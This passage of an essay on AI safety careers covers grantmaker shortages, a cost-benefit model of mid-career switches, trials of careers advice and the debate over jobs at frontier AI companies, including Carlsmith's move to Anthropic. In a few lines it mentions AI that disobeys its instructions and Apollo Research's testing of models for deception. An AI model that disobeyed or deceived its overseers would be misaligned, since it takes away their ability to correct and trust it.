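Grantmakers, who decide which projects a foundation funds, may be the scarcest group. Only 30 to 60 work on AI safety worldwide. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) told potential applicants that a new hire would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year.

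One organisation received 670 applications for a single special-projects job. For such posts, employers usually want both professional experience and a close knowledge of AI safety. Most candidates have only one of these, such as a head of operations from an ordinary company who is new to the field, or a recent graduate who knows the field but has little work experience.

Employers create some of the difficulty themselves. In 25 interviews from 2026, mostly with experienced professionals trying to enter the field, one person described an eight-stage hiring process that took eight months, for a job managing a small team. Others had met interviewers who screened for attendance at community events, or had found job descriptions that combined several professions. Some said the field hadn't recognised strategic communications as a profession. A public health worker with more than 20 years' experience,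 commenting on the interviews, had heard that former government employees were too "rigid and rule-bound" for AI work. If employers are overlooking good people for reasons like these, a rejection is weaker evidence that the engineer lacks ability than she might fear.

### When a search is worth what it costs

A model posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025 treats a mid-career change as a bet made by someone who leaves her job to search full time. Suitable openings appear at a rate of *L* a year, she applies for all of them, and each application succeeds with probability *p*. While she searches, she loses *b* dollars a year in earnings and savings.

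If she succeeds, she gains *U* dollars a year, which is the dollar value she puts on the good she would do in the new job minus the pay and donations she would give up. She discounts future years at a rate *r*, perhaps because she expects AGI to make the job obsolete, so a gain of *U* every year is worth *U*/*r* today.

Searching therefore brings in *LpU*/*r* a year on average and costs *b*. It is worthwhile if

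*LpU*/*r* > *b*

and the chance per application at which she breaks even is

*p*\* = *rb* / (*LU*)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the engineer discounts at 20% a year, searching costs her $60,000 a year, 24 suitable jobs appear each year, and the change would be worth $50,000 a year to her. Then *p*\* is 0.2 × 60,000 ÷ (24 × 50,000), or 1%. Getting one of these jobs is worth $250,000 to her today (50,000 ÷ 0.2), so a 1% chance of getting one is worth $2,500. Two applications a month are therefore worth $5,000, which equals her monthly search cost.

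In six months she would make about 12 applications and have an 11% chance of at least one success. She would break even on average, but there is an 89% chance that the search would cost her $30,000 and get her nothing. An adviser can therefore be right to recommend the attempt even though most people who follow the advice will fail, but an adviser who doesn't mention the 89% chance of failure is misleading her.

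The full value of a search lasting up to *T* years is

(*LpU*/*r* − *b*) × (1 − e^(−(*r* + *Lp*)*T*)) / (*r* + *Lp*)

The second factor is the discounted expected length of the search, which ends when she finds a job. It is always positive, so a longer search increases the expected gain or loss but never turns one into the other. With the numbers above, six months of searching is worth about $25,000 if her chance per application is 2% and about −$14,000 if it is 0.5%, and hardly anyone could tell those two chances apart in advance.

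The formula also assumes that a rejection doesn't lower the estimated chance that the next application succeeds, which the model's author admits is optimistic. Suppose one person in ten has a 10% chance with each application and the other nine have no chance. The average chance per application is still 1%, but the chance of succeeding within 12 applications falls from 11% to 7%. If the engineer fails 12 times, the probability that she is one of those with any chance drops from 10% to 3%, and she should probably stop.

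*U* is just as sensitive to assumptions. Suppose the engineer values the good done in the new job at $140,000 a year and would give up $90,000 a year in pay and donations, so *U* is $50,000, as in the example. If the runner-up would have done 40% of that good, her own contribution is only $84,000 and *U* falls to −$6,000, which makes the change a loss to her even if she is certain to get the job.

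### What one more applicant adds

The second part of the model covers how many people should try. In it, the number of jobs is fixed, and employers always pick the best candidates. An extra applicant helps only if she is better than the weakest person the employers would otherwise have hired, and then only by the difference between them. Each failed attempt also has a public cost, mainly the donations the person stopped making.

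The answer depends on how talent varies. Its distribution could be light-tailed, as with height, where very few people are many times the average, or heavy-tailed, as with wealth, where a few people are vastly above it. The table uses an exponential distribution as the light-tailed example and a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2 as the heavy-tailed one. Its figures are multiples of what an average applicant would achieve.

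| Talent | Share of applicants hired | Average hire | Average hire's advantage over the person displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-tailed | 1 in 25 | 4.2 | 1 |
| Light-tailed | 1 in 100 | 5.6 | 1 |
| Heavy-tailed | 1 in 25 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Heavy-tailed | 1 in 100 | 10 | 5 |

If ability among applicants has a light-tailed distribution, a larger pool raises the ability of the person hired and the runner-up by the same amount. The gap between them doesn't grow, so a huge pool mostly means that more people fail to get the job. If the distribution is heavy-tailed, the gap grows with the number of applicants, and being chosen over a hundred rivals is evidence of exceptional ability.

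Suppose there are 100 jobs, an average applicant would do $100,000 of good a year in one of them, the discount rate is 20%, and each failed search costs charities $9,000 in donations. Recruiters should keep encouraging people to apply until one more applicant would add less than $9,000 of expected good. They should stop at about 5,600 applicants if talent follows the light-tailed distribution, and at about 77,000 if it follows the heavy-tailed one, which has the same average.

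The original post goes further, arguing that far too many people will apply even if they all understand this. In one of its heavy-tailed examples, the total good peaks at about 11,600 applicants, but people keep applying until there are more than 178,000. The post attributes the gap to a difference in thresholds. The typical applicant, a software engineer, gives away $18,000 a year, so the total good falls once one more applicant adds less than that. But she keeps applying because her own threshold for one more application is only about $690.

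These thresholds aren't comparable, because $690 applies to a single application and $18,000 is a year's giving. The calculation also assumes that one application is as likely to succeed as a full year of competing, and that each person makes many applications a year, which implies more hires than there are jobs. The figure of 178,000 is therefore much too high. A failed six-month search costs the software engineer about $25,000 and her charities about $9,000, so she already has more reason to end the search than they have to want it ended.

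A simpler explanation for crowding still holds. Many applicants probably ignore replaceability and credit themselves with all the good done in the job, which overstates their contribution by a factor of four or five in the light-tailed rows of the table. People who make that mistake will apply too often whether the tails are light or heavy.

An applicant also displaces nobody if the place would otherwise stay empty. Someone who has rated hundreds of applicants for ML4Good, which runs short training courses, described a typical case in which 15 of 100 applicants meet the standard for a course with room for 25, so a sixteenth good applicant would displace nobody. The same may be true of a head of operations post that has been vacant for months. If the engineer meets the standard, she is more likely to add something by filling a place like these than by competing with junior researchers.

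The model's author concludes that mid-career people with good salaries should usually donate. If the engineer donates the $30,000 that six months of searching would cost her, the gift will certainly do some good. She should search only if she has strong evidence that a few people are far more talented than the rest and that she is one of them.

This advice assumes that she would give the money away and that the field could use it well. The second assumption has become weaker. According to Coefficient Giving, dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, but there are too few people to find and check the projects. Small donors can still fund work that a large foundation avoids, and $30,000 given carefully in this way may do more than an 11% chance of a job. If money is more plentiful than good staff, though, the engineer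 should value the job more and the donation less.

Nobody has measured the quantities needed to settle this. Kairos and many other recruiters assume that a few people will have most of the impact, but their impressions come from people they have already selected and helped. An alumnus may excel because of a brilliant supervisor. There are also no good published figures on what unsuccessful applicants spend, or on how a person's chances depend on their background. MATS's figures for summer 2026 are a start on the question of background, since they give acceptance rates by stage and subject.

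Heavy tails also justify a wide search only if employers can recognise the rare exceptional candidate when she applies. The model assumes they always can, but a recruiter with hundreds of applications may spend 30 seconds to five minutes on each.

### What unsuccessful applicants spend

Applications are the smaller burden. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) records 22 hours spent on a MATS application that didn't lead to an offer: four on the general form, 13 on questions from particular mentors, two on a coding assessment and three on a work test. If the 2,077 people who missed out in summer 2026 each spent four hours on the general form, they spent about 8,300 hours in total, or 66 for each fellow. Adding the other 18 hours for the 678 people who reached the last stage and got no offer raises this to about 160 hours per fellow. That isn't an absurd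 amount of time for choosing fellows well, but the rejected applicants who spend it get nothing in return.

People give up far more when they resign or retrain. *An AI safety career switch postmortem* describes an attempted switch by a software developer in Canada with a first-class philosophy degree from Oxford. They had noticed that AI researchers and policymakers often misunderstood each other, and wanted to help. The developer won scholarships for a master's programme that many people in AI policy had attended, wrote a thesis on how states should prepare for an AI crisis, sent research summaries to a senior official and completed a government internship. They then applied for every government job that sounded relevant, and to every organisation affiliated with the *International AI Safety Report* that was hiring, but got no interviews.

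Researchers and officials had told the developer they sounded "super-qualified". After a year with their life on hold, the developer gave up, though they don't expect to regret trying. They had seen that the work needed doing and assumed someone would pay for it, an assumption they now call an embarrassing mistake. They could have checked it before enrolling by counting vacancies and asking a few employers whether the degree would get them an interview.

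Similarly, at least three of the 18 professionals in the 2026 interviews had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families, and seven could no longer justify continuing. Most of the 18 volunteered after reading an earlier article about problems with hiring, so they have probably had a worse time than the average applicant. Still, their accounts show that people can lose years to a failed career change.

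The organisations that encourage people to apply don't bear these losses. More applicants give a fellowship a better choice of fellows and an impressive number to show funders. After two years at Open Philanthropy, Hazell wrote in *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives* (2025) that the return on funding such programmes had been surprisingly high. The return could be high even if applicants are wasting a lot of effort, because a funder doesn't pay for their time.

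Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* offers a calculator for deciding whether an application is worth the time. The applicant adds the stipend to the value of the contacts, experience and good done, subtracts what she would otherwise earn, and multiplies the result by her chance of acceptance. She then adds £10 for what she learns by applying and subtracts the value of the time she spends on the application.

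One example is an undergraduate who has a 2% chance of getting the fellowship and would otherwise earn £3,000. The fellowship pays £7,500 and is worth another £8,000 to the student in other ways. Applying takes four hours, valued at £20 each, so the expected gain is 0.02 × £12,500 + £10 − £80, or £180. Another example is an early-career professional who has a 10% chance, would give up £16,000 in income and values their time at £60 an hour. The professional has an expected loss of £20 if applying takes three hours and an expected gain of £40 if it takes two.

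A discouraged applicant replied that a few people probably had a good chance and most had almost none. The applicant added that someone who is already applying everywhere has to give up another application to make this one, and that repeated rejection is demoralising. Pivotal suggested that applicants include the unpleasantness of applying in the value they put on their time, so an unemployed person who hates applying might value an hour at £200. That is a fair answer to the point about demoralisation, but it doesn't help applicants find out whether they have a good chance.

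Pivotal also notes that each application slightly lowers everyone else's chances. If the number of places is fixed, these losses add up to exactly the chance that the new applicant gains. The stipend and the contacts go to one person instead of another. An applicant can therefore use the calculator to judge whether applying is good for her, but not whether it is good for the field.

Better feedback would help people decide when to stop trying and when to continue. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* compares rejection letters from more than 20 organisations. Almost all of them invite the person to apply again, and nearly half recommend BlueDot, which runs introductory courses that many applicants have already taken. Many programmes send the same letter to applicants who just missed a place and those with no realistic chance. ML4Good, by contrast, has seven versions of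 its letter, including one that invites overqualified applicants to teach. Even one extra sentence saying whether the applicant ranked in the top or bottom half would help.

### Making the attempt cheaper

The engineer can learn something about her chances before she resigns, by applying for several jobs while still working at the bank or by taking on a small project at weekends. In the earlier example, where one person in ten has a real chance, 12 rejections cut her probability of being that person to 3%. She would learn just as much from those rejections while employed, and would keep the $30,000. But job tests that require days of travel, and fellowships that require months of full-time work, are hard to fit around her job.

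A career transition grant, which pays someone's living costs while they retrain, also reduces the risk. If a grant covered $45,000 of the $60,000 a year that searching costs the engineer, her break-even chance would fall from 1% to 0.25%. The funder would bear the cost of the grant, but it can spread that cost over many people and has seen more candidates than she has. The model's author suggests that anyone who is refused such a grant should keep their job. This seems too strict because there are few grantmakers and they have little time, but a refusal is still some evidence against changing careers.

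She could also start an organisation instead of competing for an existing post. If it survives, it will create jobs. Five of the professionals in the 2026 interviews had started building something of their own after months of unsuccessful applications. But many new organisations fail, and incubators and funders tend to want a record in the field, which most of these people lack. Kairos plans to open an incubator for non-technical projects in early 2027, but wants founders who already know the field well. She would take less risk by pressing the bank where she works to take AI safety seriously. A bank that buys AI systems has some influence over its suppliers.

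Younger people usually lose less when a career change fails, so they can accept a higher chance of failure. An undergraduate who spends a summer on a fellowship gives up perhaps £3,000 of part-time earnings and has no mortgage. Kairos also thinks the benefits now come sooner. It estimates that its most promising participants take five to nine months to start contributing, down from an earlier estimate of one to three years. That estimate covers only about the top tenth of people in SPAR and the top 30% in its programme for student organisers, so it is a poor guide to how long a typical applicant would take.

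Kairos attributes much of the speed of career changes into AI safety to urgency. More people are dropping out of university to work on AI safety, or leaving well-paid jobs to retrain quickly. Students who drop out lose part of the advantage of being young, because a failed attempt is easy to recover from mainly when there is a degree to go back to.

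## What career advice has been shown to change

Suppose the engineer at the bank talks to a careers adviser for an hour and a year later is working in AI security. The adviser will probably count her as a success, but she might have moved anyway, since people who book such calls are already thinking about a change.

Many people who change careers after getting advice may have done so without it. Suppose an adviser talks to 1,000 people, 300 of whom would have moved into AI safety anyway, and the calls raise this number to 330. The adviser can truthfully report that a third of the people advised entered the field, but the calls caused only 30 of the moves. Measuring this effect requires knowing what similar people did without a call. The most reliable method is a randomised trial, in which chance decides which applicants get the advice.

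No AI safety careers service seems to have published such a trial. The closest evidence comes from two trials by Animal Advocacy Careers, a nonprofit that helps people find work improving the lives of animals.

### Two trials in animal advocacy

One trial tested a one-hour advice call, similar to those 80,000 Hours gives. The other tested an online course of about nine weeks on animal advocacy, effective altruism and career strategy, which ended with help writing a career plan. Animal Advocacy Careers registered both designs in advance. For each service, it invited a random half of the applicants and told the rest that it couldn't offer them a place.

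| | Advice call | Online course |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 134 | 321 |
| Invited | 68 | 161 |
| Took part | 62 had a call | 120 completed at least a tenth, 42 completed it all |
| Staff time to set up and run | about 15 weeks | about 10 weeks |

Six months after people applied, a survey asked about their attitudes, their career plans, what they had done about their careers, and how much good they expected to do. People invited to a call scored 1.05 points higher than the control group on what they had done about their careers. Very roughly, for every ten people invited, one more had found a new role that they thought would help animals, one more had substantially changed how much they donated or volunteered, and two more had changed which charities they supported. Those invited also expected to do more good, by about a quarter of a step on the answer scale.

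The course had its clearest effect on career plans, where the invited group scored 0.67 points higher. Most of that difference would appear if, for every ten people invited, about two more made small changes to their long-term plans and one or two more made small changes to the job they planned to apply for next. Neither service had much effect on attitudes. The staff had predicted better results but still found these impressive.

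The study compared all invitees who answered the survey, including those who never opened the course. This was the right choice because people who finish a nine-week course are probably keener than those who give up, and would have done more even without it.

But both trials were small. If 20% of the control group and 30% of the people invited to a call had found a new role, the margin of error on that 10-point difference would be about 15 points either way, even if all 134 applicants had answered. Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data using different methods and found effects of similar size, but none was statistically significant, so chance alone could plausibly have produced them. After some further analyses, Animal Advocacy Careers was somewhat reassured that the services had caused the differences.

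Unequal dropout is a more serious problem. A large share of the applicants never completed the second survey, and more dropped out of the control groups than the invited groups. Suppose each group has 50 people, the call does nothing, and ten people in each group find a new job. Everyone in the invited group answers the survey, but only 30 people in the control group do. If seven of the 20 missing people found jobs, the measured rate is 20% for the invited group and 10% for the control group, so the call appears to double the rate. If none of the missing people found jobs, the control group's rate is 33%, and the call appears harmful.

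David Reinstein, who had commented on drafts of the report, thought the dropout meant nobody could be confident that either service had an effect. He pointed to a statistical method that puts limits on the possible error. In the example, it would recalculate the effect after removing either the 20 most successful or the 20 least successful people from the invited group. The estimated effect could then range from −10 to +23 percentage points.

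Animal Advocacy Careers also used LinkedIn to compare people's roles when they applied with their roles 7.5 to 13 months later. This avoids the dropout problem and doesn't rely on answers that people might exaggerate to please the organisation that advised them. The staff thought the results were promising, but they had to judge subjectively which roles counted, and most people had probably not had time to carry out their plans. Reinstein suggested repeating the check later, with a rater who didn't know which group each person was in.

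The trials therefore offer weak evidence that advice changes what people do, and they can't show which service is better. Calls took about 3.5 times as much staff time per applicant as the course, and a rough model suggested that a larger version of the course would be about twice as cost-effective. But small changes to the inputs changed the model's result greatly, and the two services attracted different people, with applicants for calls tending to know effective altruism better already.

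It is unclear how far these results apply to AI safety. The calls were much like those an AI safety adviser gives, and the applicants also hoped to do good through their work. However, some of the measured change was in donations and volunteering, which don't depend on an employer's agreement. A call that persuades more people to apply for AI safety jobs may only increase competition for the same jobs. Applicants for AI advice may also have heard so much of it already that one more call adds little. On the other hand, a software engineer who has never heard of AI security as a career could learn more in an hour than a committed animal advocate would. The trials show that a small organisation can randomise careers advice, and that the difficult part is keeping track of the people it turns away.

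### What 80,000 Hours counts

80,000 Hours has far more data than Animal Advocacy Careers but no control group. In 2024 it received 9,444 applications for advice and held 1,317 calls, or about one call for every seven applications. People rated the usefulness of the calls 6.03 out of 7 on average, according to 80,000 Hours' review of 2023 to mid-2025. The staff say they would have framed this review less positively if they had had more time to write about problems.

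The average rating of the calls has stayed between 5.88 and 6.03 since 2020, while applications for them have grown tenfold. The ratings are good evidence that people don't feel the calls waste their time. But someone can find a call useful because it confirmed a plan they already had, and someone whose call led to a year of failed applications rated it before knowing the outcome.

Selection makes the later outcomes harder to interpret. 80,000 Hours has raised its standard for accepting applicants and now also offers calls to talented people who could contribute to AI safety soon. Both changes make sense if the most promising people also benefit most from advice. But these people would do better than average without any advice, so their success rate could rise even if the calls became less helpful.

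80,000 Hours has more concrete results for its job board. It knows of 142 people who landed opportunities in 2024 that they had found there, including some volunteer projects and grants. It thinks the true number could be up to three times as high, because many people never report back. The board's effect is also uncertain because some of the 142 would have seen the same vacancy elsewhere, and some took a post that a runner-up would have filled almost as well.

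For its late-2025 update, 80,000 Hours instead surveyed 91 employers and learned of about 181 new placements. Among the 45 that gave usable answers, about 21% of the top candidates had come from the job board. The median employer rated the board 8 out of 10 as a source of applicants, the same as in 2024, although more weak candidates were now coming from it. Employers can judge the quality of applicants better than the applicants can, but the top candidates who came through the board might have applied without it.

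The closest measure of what would have happened otherwise comes from 80,000 Hours' headhunting service, which gives employers lists of suitable people. From 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours ran 491 searches and learned of 24 placements in which the search made some difference, about one for every 20 searches. More than half of the searches took place in 2025, so some may have led to hires later. For 15 of the placements, staff checked that the employer had not been considering the person and that the person had not applied by another route, and concluded that the posts would probably have stayed unfilled.

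The check doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it shows that the search introduced the two sides, but without it the employer might have hired someone else. The service helped place more than 40 people between 2025 and August 2026, according to De Santis in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting*. About half of the people employers hired for the posts it searched for had never been in its database of more than 16,000 candidates. Employers can evidently fill many of these posts without the headhunters, probably including some of the 15.

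80,000 Hours cut its marketing spending from about $3 million a year to $1 million after an internal analysis in 2025 found that its advertisements were not attracting the most promising users as cheaply as the staff wanted. It had spent $4.8 million over two and a half years on social media advertising and YouTube sponsorships, and the campaigns had generally met or exceeded expectations. If the staff had judged the campaigns by subscribers alone, they would have had good reason to expand them, because the newsletter list doubled from about 279,000 subscribers at the end of 2022 to 563,000 at the end of 2024.

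Some organisations try to subtract what would have happened anyway. Animal Advocacy Careers (2022) devised a unit worth roughly as much as a top candidate appearing from nowhere and taking an average job at an effective animal charity. It interviewed people who had found relevant jobs after taking its course, and estimated that the course had produced five such units. High Impact Professionals, which helps experienced workers move into jobs that do more good, estimates that it supported more than 50 career transitions in 2025 and had $2.5 million of counterfactual impact across all its programmes. It also removed a few transitions from its earlier totals because they had never happened.

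Adjusted figures like these are better than raw counts, but they rest on guesses by people who have an interest in the answer. Alumni may overstate the effect of an organisation that was kind to them, and few people can say accurately what they would have done otherwise.

A funder also can't work out what the whole system achieves by adding up the reports of different organisations. The engineer might hear about AI security on a podcast, take an introductory course, talk to an adviser and find her job on a job board. If she needed all four, each organisation can correctly say that she would not have changed careers without it, and together they will count four career changes instead of one. If either the course or the call with the adviser would have been enough without the other, removing just one would have changed nothing, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero, even though she would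 not have changed careers if both had been missing.

### Following up fellows

AI safety fellowships last months instead of an hour, so they could plausibly change careers much more. ARENA, which teaches machine learning skills for AI safety, reported that the 29 participants in its five-week course in early 2026 rated their enjoyment 9.7 out of 10 on average. Such high ratings are common at the end of an intensive course with good company. They are useful for improving the teaching, but they can't show where the participants will be working in two years.

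MATS has followed its alumni for longer. In 2024, 72 people from its first four programmes answered a survey, and 78% of them were working on alignment, either in a job or internship (49%) or independently (29%). Only 46% of alumni replied, so the true figure could range from about 36%, if none of the others worked on alignment, to about 90%, if all of them did. MATS now says about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security, which agrees with the count of fellowship alumni described earlier.

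In the same survey, 78% of respondents said that a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. The combined figure doesn't show how many answered "probably", which matters because someone who is quite unsure can honestly answer "possibly". Also, 30% of the alumni said they would have attended without a stipend, and people that determined would often have found another way into the field.

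Even so, a fellowship could help these people by getting them there sooner, and 24% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by at least a month. The programme's effects may also be concentrated in a few cases. One respondent wrote that Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, would not exist without MATS. If that is right, this effect could matter more than dozens of ordinary placements, yet it would barely change an average across alumni. MATS also had bad effects, including on one person who came away feeling that they had no place in the AI safety community and said the programme had slowed their involvement.

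A later MATS survey, from 2025, asked 123 respondents how the programme had helped. They mentioned better research or technical skills 32 times, and stronger résumés, professional connections and references from mentors 75 times in total. Better skills make a fellow more productive in any job, whereas a better résumé may only move them ahead of someone equally good. It does also help employers find capable people faster. MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to reply, and treats the results as an upper limit on its impact.

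A job in AI safety is also only an indirect measure of lower risk, because the fellow still has to do useful work and an AI company or government has to act on it. Nobody can observe the change in the risk of catastrophe, so evaluators will have to use some substitute. They could get closer by asking independent experts to judge people's work after a few years, without telling the experts who had been a fellow.

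### A trial that would do better

80,000 Hours turns down most people who apply for a career advice call, so it could run a randomized trial without giving fewer calls. It could accept the strongest applicants as usual, reject those it clearly can't help, and draw lots among the rest. Applicants would learn about the lottery before applying. The staff would publish their definition of success in advance. Two years later, someone who didn't know which applicants had received a call would check public records of everyone's jobs. Paying people well to answer a survey would reduce the dropout that spoiled the animal advocacy trials.

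The trial would need to be large. Suppose 10% of the people in the lottery would move into AI safety within two years without a call, and a call raises this to 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the trial would need about 680 people in each group. Calling everyone in one group would take roughly half the calls 80,000 Hours gives in a year.

If a call raised the rate by only two percentage points, the trial would need about 3,800 people in each group to detect the effect. An increase that small could still be worthwhile. Each extra call took Animal Advocacy Careers two hours of staff time, so the increase would mean one additional career change for every 100 hours of work. A small trial that finds no effect therefore can't show that calls are a waste of time, although it could rule out the large effects that advisers' success stories suggest.

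The trial should also record what happens to people who try to change careers and fail. If a call led five more people in every hundred to find a job in AI safety and another 20 to resign and find nothing, a count of placements would include only the five. For each success, the researchers could ask the employer what it would have done if that person had not applied. The answers would show how often a placement added someone to the field rather than replacing one good candidate with another.

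A lottery is harder to arrange for a fellowship. MATS's mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and some staff think the field shouldn't risk a weaker cohort when AGI may be only a few years away. MATS could instead compare people who were just accepted with people who just missed a place, using application records it already holds. MATS (2026) found that applications explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows in three cohorts. A coding test that helped people get in didn't predict those ratings at all. So people just above and just below the cutoff are probably quite similar.

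MATS made 126 offers for summer 2026 and put another 63 people on a waiting list. With groups of that size, a gap of about 15 percentage points in the share working in AI safety would be distinguishable from chance, and pooling several programmes would make smaller effects detectable. The comparison would show whether a programme makes a difference to the people it could most easily have turned away, which a funder needs to know before paying for more places. It would reveal little about the very best fellows, who may produce most of the value but are also the most likely to succeed without help.

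## Whether to take, refuse or leave a job at an AI company

Safety researchers disagree about jobs at frontier AI companies more than about any other career advice. These companies, which develop the most capable AI models, employ many of the people who work on AI safety and also build the systems that worry them. If an engineer left a bank to join a safety team at OpenAI or Anthropic, a careers service would probably count her as a success, but some safety researchers would think she had made a catastrophe more likely.

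### How one job can both lower and raise the risk

The best-known guide is 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), which the staff last revised substantially in August 2024. Their recommendation is "it's complicated". They think a job at one of these companies is the best option for some readers, but that some of the jobs could be extremely harmful.

People who recommend working at AI companies favour jobs aimed directly at catastrophic risks. A safety researcher can study stronger models and use more computing power inside a company than outside. A security engineer can stop thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone in internal policy can help decide which tests a model must pass before release, and rivals may adopt similar tests. Anthropic published a policy of this kind in 2023, and 80,000 Hours thinks it influenced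 similar ones at OpenAI and Google DeepMind the following year.

An employee may also influence the company informally by raising concerns with colleagues. 80,000 Hours doesn't think this should be a big reason to take a job. It often won't work, and someone who argues badly for caution can make the whole case for it look unconvincing.

The staff also think the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies bring powerful AI closer, which leaves less time to make it safe. They think building larger models speeds up progress most. They advise against capabilities work (making models more powerful) and against jobs in sales, marketing, fundraising and operations, unless the applicant trusts the company's leadership enough to feel "awesome" about it.

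Safety work can also speed up AI development. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a company trains a model to give answers that human raters prefer. Many people regard this as an alignment technique, but it also made chatbots much easier to sell. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research lowers the risk on balance, but admits that people dispute which research does.

On the optimistic estimate used earlier, one more safety worker cuts the risk by 0.0013 percentage points. Suppose each extra month before AGI cuts it by half a point, because people have more time to prepare. Each day then cuts it by about 0.017 points, so bringing AGI forward by roughly two hours would cancel the worker's contribution.

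One expert whom 80,000 Hours surveyed compared a new capabilities researcher with the roughly 6,000 authors who attended NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in 2021. If AGI is four years away and adding one researcher to those 6,000 speeds up progress proportionally, AGI arrives about six hours sooner. On these figures, a safety researcher does more harm than good if more than about a third of her work speeds up AI as much as capabilities work does.

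The half-point is a guess. If a month is worth only a tenth of a point, she does more good than harm even if all her work speeds up AI. Delay could even be dangerous. If computing power keeps growing while research slows, progress might be faster later, when AI is closer to being dangerous. People in the field call this a hardware overhang.

Some people whom 80,000 Hours consulted warned that employees at AI companies come to worry less about AI risk because their colleagues worry less. High pay makes it harder to leave, especially when the company rewards people for staying. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to make departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it. 80,000 Hours therefore advises employees to keep friends and savings outside the company and to be ready to quit. It also warns that companies have encouraged applicants for safety jobs to try out for other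 roles.

Parts of the guide are out of date. It says powerful AI could plausibly arrive in "the next few decades", but 80,000 Hours now talks about AGI within the next decade. A shorter timeline weakens one of the guide's main arguments for joining, that a junior employee gains skills and contacts to use later.

### The case for refusing

Some researchers tell every software engineer who asks not to work at frontier AI companies. They argue that these companies mainly produce more capable AI, and that no company has a workable plan for controlling machines smarter than people. In their view, anyone who helps such a company succeed is helping to build something that could kill everyone.

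People who advise against working at AI companies don't think joining a safety team avoids the problem. They argue that the company will use any discovery that improves its products, whatever the researcher intended. A respected safety team also reassures governments, customers and nervous recruits that someone is dealing with the danger, which makes it easier for the company to continue developing AI. Managers have little reason to fund research that might show they should stop.

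A new employee who hopes to raise the alarm in an emergency may never see the evidence, because companies tend to keep their most sensitive work among senior staff. She can probably raise the alarm only once, because the company is likely to keep a known whistleblower away from sensitive projects, so she may wait for clearer evidence until it is too late. To change the company's direction from within, she would have to gain influence without adopting her colleagues' outlook, then persuade them to act against their own financial interests.

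Critics also think an applicant who refuses a job at an AI company gives up less than she may suppose. These companies are among the most selective employers in the world, so someone who can get a job there can probably do good research at METR or a government institute.

The case against working at an AI company is strongest for capabilities jobs and jobs taken in the vague hope of gaining influence, and weaker for specific safety jobs. Someone inside the company has to apply what outside researchers discover. One defender of these jobs argued that raising the chance of safe superintelligence from 20% to 20.01% would be an incredible achievement for one person. Critics reply that the chance is far below 20% and that speeding up the companies leaves outside researchers less time.

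Much of this disagreement is technical. People who expect successful alignment to look like ordinary machine learning research tend to think AI companies are the best place to do it. Those who expect today's methods to fail on superhuman AI think the same research gives false reassurance. An engineer can't settle that question before she answers a job offer, so she has to decide whose technical judgement to trust.

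### Joe Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts many of the critics' premises but joined Anthropic anyway, after almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he came to lead a team studying how powerful AI might change the world. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) gave a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's entire future. He thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, and that nobody, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence.

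Carlsmith joined Anthropic to help design the character of its model, Claude, and the document that sets out how Claude should behave. He thinks this is an unprecedented philosophical problem and that his background suits it unusually well. He concedes that most of the danger may come from AI that disobeys its instructions, which better instructions wouldn't prevent. But he also wanted to get direct experience of decisions he had written about from a distance, and to work with the people most likely to put alignment methods into practice.

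Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. A company at the frontier can publish safety research on the latest models, demonstrate their dangerous behaviour and support regulation. He is wary of assuming that Anthropic will do these things when they would badly damage its business. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he notes that a fair comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

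His decision doesn't depend on that judgement. He agrees that someone who joins an organisation should expect, by default, to strengthen whatever it already does. But a particular job can do good inside a harmful organisation, and he thinks several safety researchers he knows have such jobs. He also rejects the idea that people worried about AI should work only on restricting it from outside. A pause would allow more time for research, but somebody has to do it, and insiders can help bring about restrictions by sharing evidence of danger.

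To protect his independence, Carlsmith agreed with Anthropic before joining that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there, and could otherwise publish freely as long as he spoke for himself. He would treat being unable to write what he wanted as a strong reason to leave. He had no remedy for the worry that Anthropic already employs too many of the field's best people, and accepted that he was adding to the problem by joining.

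Carlsmith had the most trouble with the company's shares. A commenter asked why someone whose work might show that a model was unsafe should own shares that would lose value as a result. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real but planned to accept the shares for now, because they would let him donate money and give him and his family more freedom. An Anthropic employee said their own shares hardly affected their decisions, and another commenter replied that people don't notice everything that influences them.

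Wanting to give the money away doesn't remove the conflict of interest. According to one employee, Anthropic matches share donations from relatively early staff three to one, on up to half of their shares, and those from later staff one to one, on up to a quarter. An early employee who gives away $1 million of shares can therefore direct $4 million to charity. Someone who plans to spend that money on AI safety has an altruistic reason to want the company to prosper.

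Carlsmith makes a good case for joining an AI company if a person has an unusual skill, a particular job in mind, a public record of their views and other places to work. The engineer has good engineering judgement, but she would join without his reputation or bargaining power. His reasons for joining apply to her less than his precautions do.

### Whether someone else would do the job anyway

Carlsmith thinks the only kind of argument that could currently justify trying to build superintelligence is that somebody else may build it otherwise. Employees defend their own jobs in the same way. Philosophers were discussing this argument long before AI companies existed.

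In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, a newly qualified chemist who is in poor health and can't find work. His wife supports the family, and their small children are suffering from the strain. An older colleague can get George a job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague points out that the laboratory will carry on without George. If George refuses, the job will go to a man who has no such scruples and would probably pursue the research more eagerly.

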